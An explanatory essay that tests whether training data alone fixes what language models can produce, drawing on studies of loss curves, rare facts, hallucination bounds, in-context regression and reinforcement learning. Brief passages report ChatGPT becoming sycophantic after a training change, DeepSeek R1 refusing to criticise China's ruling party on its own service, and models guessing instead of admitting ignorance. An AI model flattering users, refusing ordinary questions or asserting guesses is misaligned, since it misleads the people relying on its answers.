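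CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, instead lists data as one of five influences on a model's behaviour. The others are the training goal, the architecture, the software around the model and the text of the conversation. In April 2025, for example, changes to the later stages of ChatGPT's training made it more sycophantic, and OpenAI had to withdraw them. CSET also reports that DeepSeek R1 refused to criticise China's ruling party on DeepSeek's own service, but not when people downloaded the model and ran it themselves.

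### Possible, likely and reachable outputs

The claim can mean three different things, depending on which outputs count as ones a model "can produce".

The training data doesn't limit what a model can produce if every possible output counts. The last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so every string has some chance of appearing. That chance may be too small to matter in practice. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 would write a particular 100-token passage about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even random tokens would eventually form a correct solution, so they judge models by what the models produce in at most a thousand or so attempts.

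The claim that training data sets what a model can produce is more informative when applied to likely outputs, meaning what a model writes within a realistic number of attempts. It is most ambitious when applied to reachable outputs, which include anything the model could arrive at by combining what it has learned, searching through many attempts or training further on its own work. The data could largely determine what a model is likely to write and still leave it able to reach results that nobody has written down.

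### Losses on different kinds of text

The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues, which predicts the data exponent from the statistics of text, already suggested that the training text affects how fast loss falls. It also affects which other texts a model predicts well. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, measured the loss of each model on several datasets, using more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They plotted the loss on one dataset against the loss on another and fitted a curve:

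L_y = K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x and L_y are the two losses, E_x and E_y are the lowest losses that models with that training data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. For test questions, the researchers calculated the loss only on the correct answer.

They then changed one part of the training setup at a time. Changing the training data moved the models to a clearly different curve. Changing the tokeniser made little difference, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which does not use attention. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect on the curve. The table shows the losses of models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu consists of educational web pages, C4 is a filtered crawl of the web, and the version of The Pile used for training leaves out copyrighted text.

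| Training data | The Pile: Llama | The Pile: Mamba | MMLU answers: Llama | MMLU answers: Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.89 | 4.02 | 2.24 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | 2.75 | 2.75 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| C4 | 4.05 | 4.13 | 5.33 | 5.04 |

Switching the training data changed the loss by up to 1.38 on The Pile and 3.09 on MMLU, while switching between Llama and Mamba changed it by at most 0.13 and 0.29.

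This is good evidence that data matter more than design for what a model predicts well, but size is also important. The data determine the curve that relates loss on one dataset to loss on the other, and a model's size and training determine how far it moves along that curve. A larger model stays on the same curve and reaches lower losses on both datasets.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied mostly small models, trained in conventional ways. Other work has found exceptions. The mixture-of-experts models of Abnar and colleagues did worse on reading comprehension than models with the same loss and a larger share of active parameters. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also cite a study in which adding layers gradually during training changed how loss translated into accuracy on tests.

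### Rare facts

The more often a fact appears in the training data, the more likely a model is to state it correctly. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to over 55% on questions with about 10,000. The count is rough, since only about 60% of a sample of these documents contained information relevant to the question.

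People who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that questions about obscure facts aren't simply harder. To test the effect of the documents directly, Kandpal and colleagues removed all the documents they had counted for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training text, and trained a new model with 4.8 billion parameters on the rest. The new model was much less accurate than the original on questions that had originally had many documents. Accuracy hardly changed on questions with few documents, because the original model had rarely answered those correctly either.

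Model size also mattered. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents in the training data, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as one with 560 million parameters trained on the same text. For rare facts, accuracy rose so slowly with size that Kandpal and colleagues estimated a model would need about a quadrillion parameters to do well, nearly 6,000 times as many as the largest BLOOM. That extrapolation comes from old models and is a poor guide to current ones, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes persistent failures on rare knowledge. Putting a relevant document in the prompt helps a model answer correctly without changing its training data.

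Gaps in the data also lead models to write false statements that appear in no training document. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about people whose birthday appears only once. By a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing, this share also estimates how often the next birthday question will be about someone whose birthday the model has never seen. People who write about birthdays usually give a date, so a model that imitates them usually will too. With 364 wrong dates available, its guess at an unseen birthday will nearly always be wrong, so it will get about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

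Their theorem gives a lower bound on the error rate that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability a model gives to its most likely answers with how often those answers occur in the training text. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and 100 million examples, a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can get close to this limit.

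The theorem covers only arbitrary facts. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which found no statistical reason for models to make errors about arithmetic or about facts that appear repeatedly in the training data. *Innovation* (2026) adds that the 2023 bound rules nothing out when the training set is too large compared with the number of possible statements missing from it.

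These errors don't have to survive later training. A system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing because most tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating a penalty in the test instructions, such as nine points off for a wrong answer and one point for a right one, so that guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure. A model trained to do well on such a test would guess less often, even with the same gaps in its knowledge. The training goal therefore affects what a model writes when it lacks a fact, although the data determine which facts it lacks.

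### Memorised tasks and general methods

The variety of the training data can determine whether a model memorises particular tasks or learns a method that also works on new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied this with small transformers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. The prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with a random input x, also eight numbers, and an output y:

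y = w · x + noise

The model had to predict each output from the examples before it. During training, every w came from a fixed pool of M tasks. The researchers then tested the model on new values of w.

The best strategy for the training tasks is to memorise the pool. A model can compare each stored w with the examples in the prompt and average the stored values, giving each one a weight proportional to

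exp(−(sum of squared errors) / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. This works badly on a task outside the pool. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, ignores the pool and calculates w from the examples alone:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X contains the inputs seen so far, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression is the best method on new tasks but does slightly worse than memorising on the training tasks.

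With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers' predictions almost exactly matched those expected from memorising the tasks. With more tasks, their predictions moved towards ridge regression. The effect of training longer on the same tasks changed sharply at a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Longer training moved the model towards memorising below that threshold and towards ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss there.

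The transformer was probably doing more than remembering the pool imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues built a version of the memorising strategy that blurred each stored task by the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it. The threshold also grew slowly, roughly doubling each time the number of dimensions in the task doubled, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially with dimension.

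The outcome depended on model size and weight decay as well as the data. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. With 8,192 tasks, longer training should therefore push the smaller model towards the general method and the larger one towards memorising the pool. Stronger weight decay also lowered the threshold. These results conflict with the claim that behaviour depends on "nothing else" but the dataset, unless that claim applies only to models much larger than these.

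The new tasks came from the same distribution as the pool, and it is unclear what would count as a separate task in ordinary text. In this setting, though, a finite set of examples was enough for the model to solve tasks outside that set.

### Reinforcement learning

Developers train most leading models further after pretraining, often by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model does not need to see anyone else's solution. But if every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

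Researchers disagree about whether this adds abilities or makes a model use its existing ones more reliably. They often compare models by pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues found that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models on a single attempt, but that the base models overtook them when the models were allowed more attempts at each problem. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than the version trained by reinforcement learning. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and for 24 of them,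 the reasoning in at least one attempt was correct throughout.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while narrowing the range of problems it solves. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, but with 128 attempts at each problem, the expected share of problems solved falls from about 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets the limit for current methods. They found that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, can extend that limit.

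Critics reply that making existing skills more reliable can create a new ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, consider a problem with five steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24% of attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 70%, the model solves the problem in 17% of attempts. They tested this by training models on single operations in four invented algebraic systems and then giving them expressions with two to five operations. Success on the longer expressions correlated with the product of the success rates for the separate steps, with coefficients of 0.69 to 0.96. Some individual skills got worse, because the training rewards average performance.

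Whether the base model could already solve the five-step problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed. With a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, it would have a 27% chance of solving the problem in 128 attempts and a 91% chance in 1,000. On a 50-step problem, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time would have about a one in 55 million chance of success per attempt, compared with 61% for a model that gets each step right 99% of the time. No realistic amount of sampling would close that gap, so the improvement from 70% to 99% per step can be called either "sharpening" or "a new ability".

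What a model learned in pretraining helps explain why the studies disagree. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of a 100-million-parameter model's training data. They pretrained it on arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. On problems this long, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found with standard tests. On longer problems, it raised pass@128 by up to 42%, but this depended on training with problems just beyond the model's existing range, such as those with 11 to 14 operations.

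The model still had to learn the components in pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue also put the same arithmetic into problems with a different everyday setting. When these problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not help the model transfer its skills to the new setting. When they made up 1%, all with two operations, the model could learn through reinforcement learning to solve problems in that setting with up to 20 operations.

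The results conflict on whether a model that has each skill separately can learn to combine them:

- Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by composing old ones.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained to reach a target number by combining given numbers could handle more numbers, and solutions with new structures.
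- In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part problems to longer chains, but it brought no improvement when the earlier training had included no combined problems.
- In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills usually failed on problems that needed both, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) suggests training on combined tasks, since this also improves the separate skills.

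Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared base models with models trained by reinforcement learning, token by token. On 120 competition problems, reinforcement learning had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed only 4% of tokens and raised accuracy to 18.4%, or 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with the word "Alright" alone raised accuracy to 13.2%.

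The base model could therefore produce most of each solution if something else chose about 4% of the tokens, which is still about 250 tokens in an average response. Concentrating the base model's probabilities on its likeliest responses did not reproduce the gain on these problems, so reinforcement learning had done more than that. With 256 attempts, the combination of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, which fits the finding that training narrows a model's range.

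The strongest evidence that pretraining data doesn't set a fixed limit on what a model can produce comes from experiments in which researchers know exactly what that data contained. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, a transformer learned during pretraining simple rules for rewriting strings of symbols, then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. It then solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even when given far more attempts.

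### Solutions to open problems

In 2026, AI models produced mathematical results that no dataset could have contained, because nobody had found them before. In May, The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics.

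The unit distance result is one of several. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi reports on solutions found by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts. Such results differ in importance, so Epoch AI uses mathematicians' opinions to sort the open problems in its benchmark into tiers of significance.

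It is not always clear how much of a result came from the model. Epoch AI counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas came unambiguously from the AI. It declined to count one solution because an author said it was practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's.

These proofs show that a model can produce things its training data don't contain. They also show the limits of describing a model as an imitation of its data, because before May 2026 the most typical continuation of a passage about Erdős's conjecture would have said that the problem was open. The training text contained many of the methods mathematicians use, and there are far more ways to combine them than anyone has tried. A thousand known results can form 10¹⁵ different sequences of five, about 67 times the number of tokens in a training set of 15 trillion.

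But new proofs do not refute jbetker's claim that models trained on the same data end up behaving the same way, because the same data might lead any sufficiently large and well-trained model to the same new proof. A proof alone also does not show how much pretraining, reinforcement learning or repeated attempts contributed to its discovery. Comparisons that hold the training data fixed are better evidence against the claim. BLOOM models of different sizes learned different numbers of facts from the same text, and the threshold in the regression experiments changed with the size of the transformer.

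### A model's own attempts as data

Someone who holds that data determine behaviour could reply that reinforcement learning also uses data, namely the model's own attempts. If those attempts count as part of the dataset, an ability gained through reinforcement learning also comes from the data.

The reply has some merit. A model's saved solutions can serve as ordinary training text for another model, which is how distillation works. The choice of problems also matters, as Zhang, Neubig and Yue found when they varied the length of the problems used for reinforcement learning.

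But the attempts depend on the model that makes them. Suppose two models get the same five-step problem, the same checking program and 64 attempts each. One model gets each step right 30% of the time and the other 70%. The first has only a 14% chance of finding a correct solution to learn from, and the second is almost certain to find one. The two models will end up with different training data because of differences in their size, design or earlier training, which, according to the original claim, do not matter. The model writes the thousands of tokens in each attempt, and the checker adds at most one bit, which marks the attempt right or wrong.

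A narrower claim is that the pretraining text, the set of problems and the checker together determine what a model will be able to do. Developers choose all three before training starts, so researchers could test the claim by training models of different sizes and designs with the same three and comparing which problems they learn to solve. The regression experiments suggest that size would make a difference.

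Search during use is harder to reconcile with the claim that training data sets what a model can produce. A model may try hundreds of approaches to a theorem while its parameters stay fixed, and it has not trained on any of those attempts. If they counted as training data, the term would cover everything a model reads or writes, and no result could contradict the claim.
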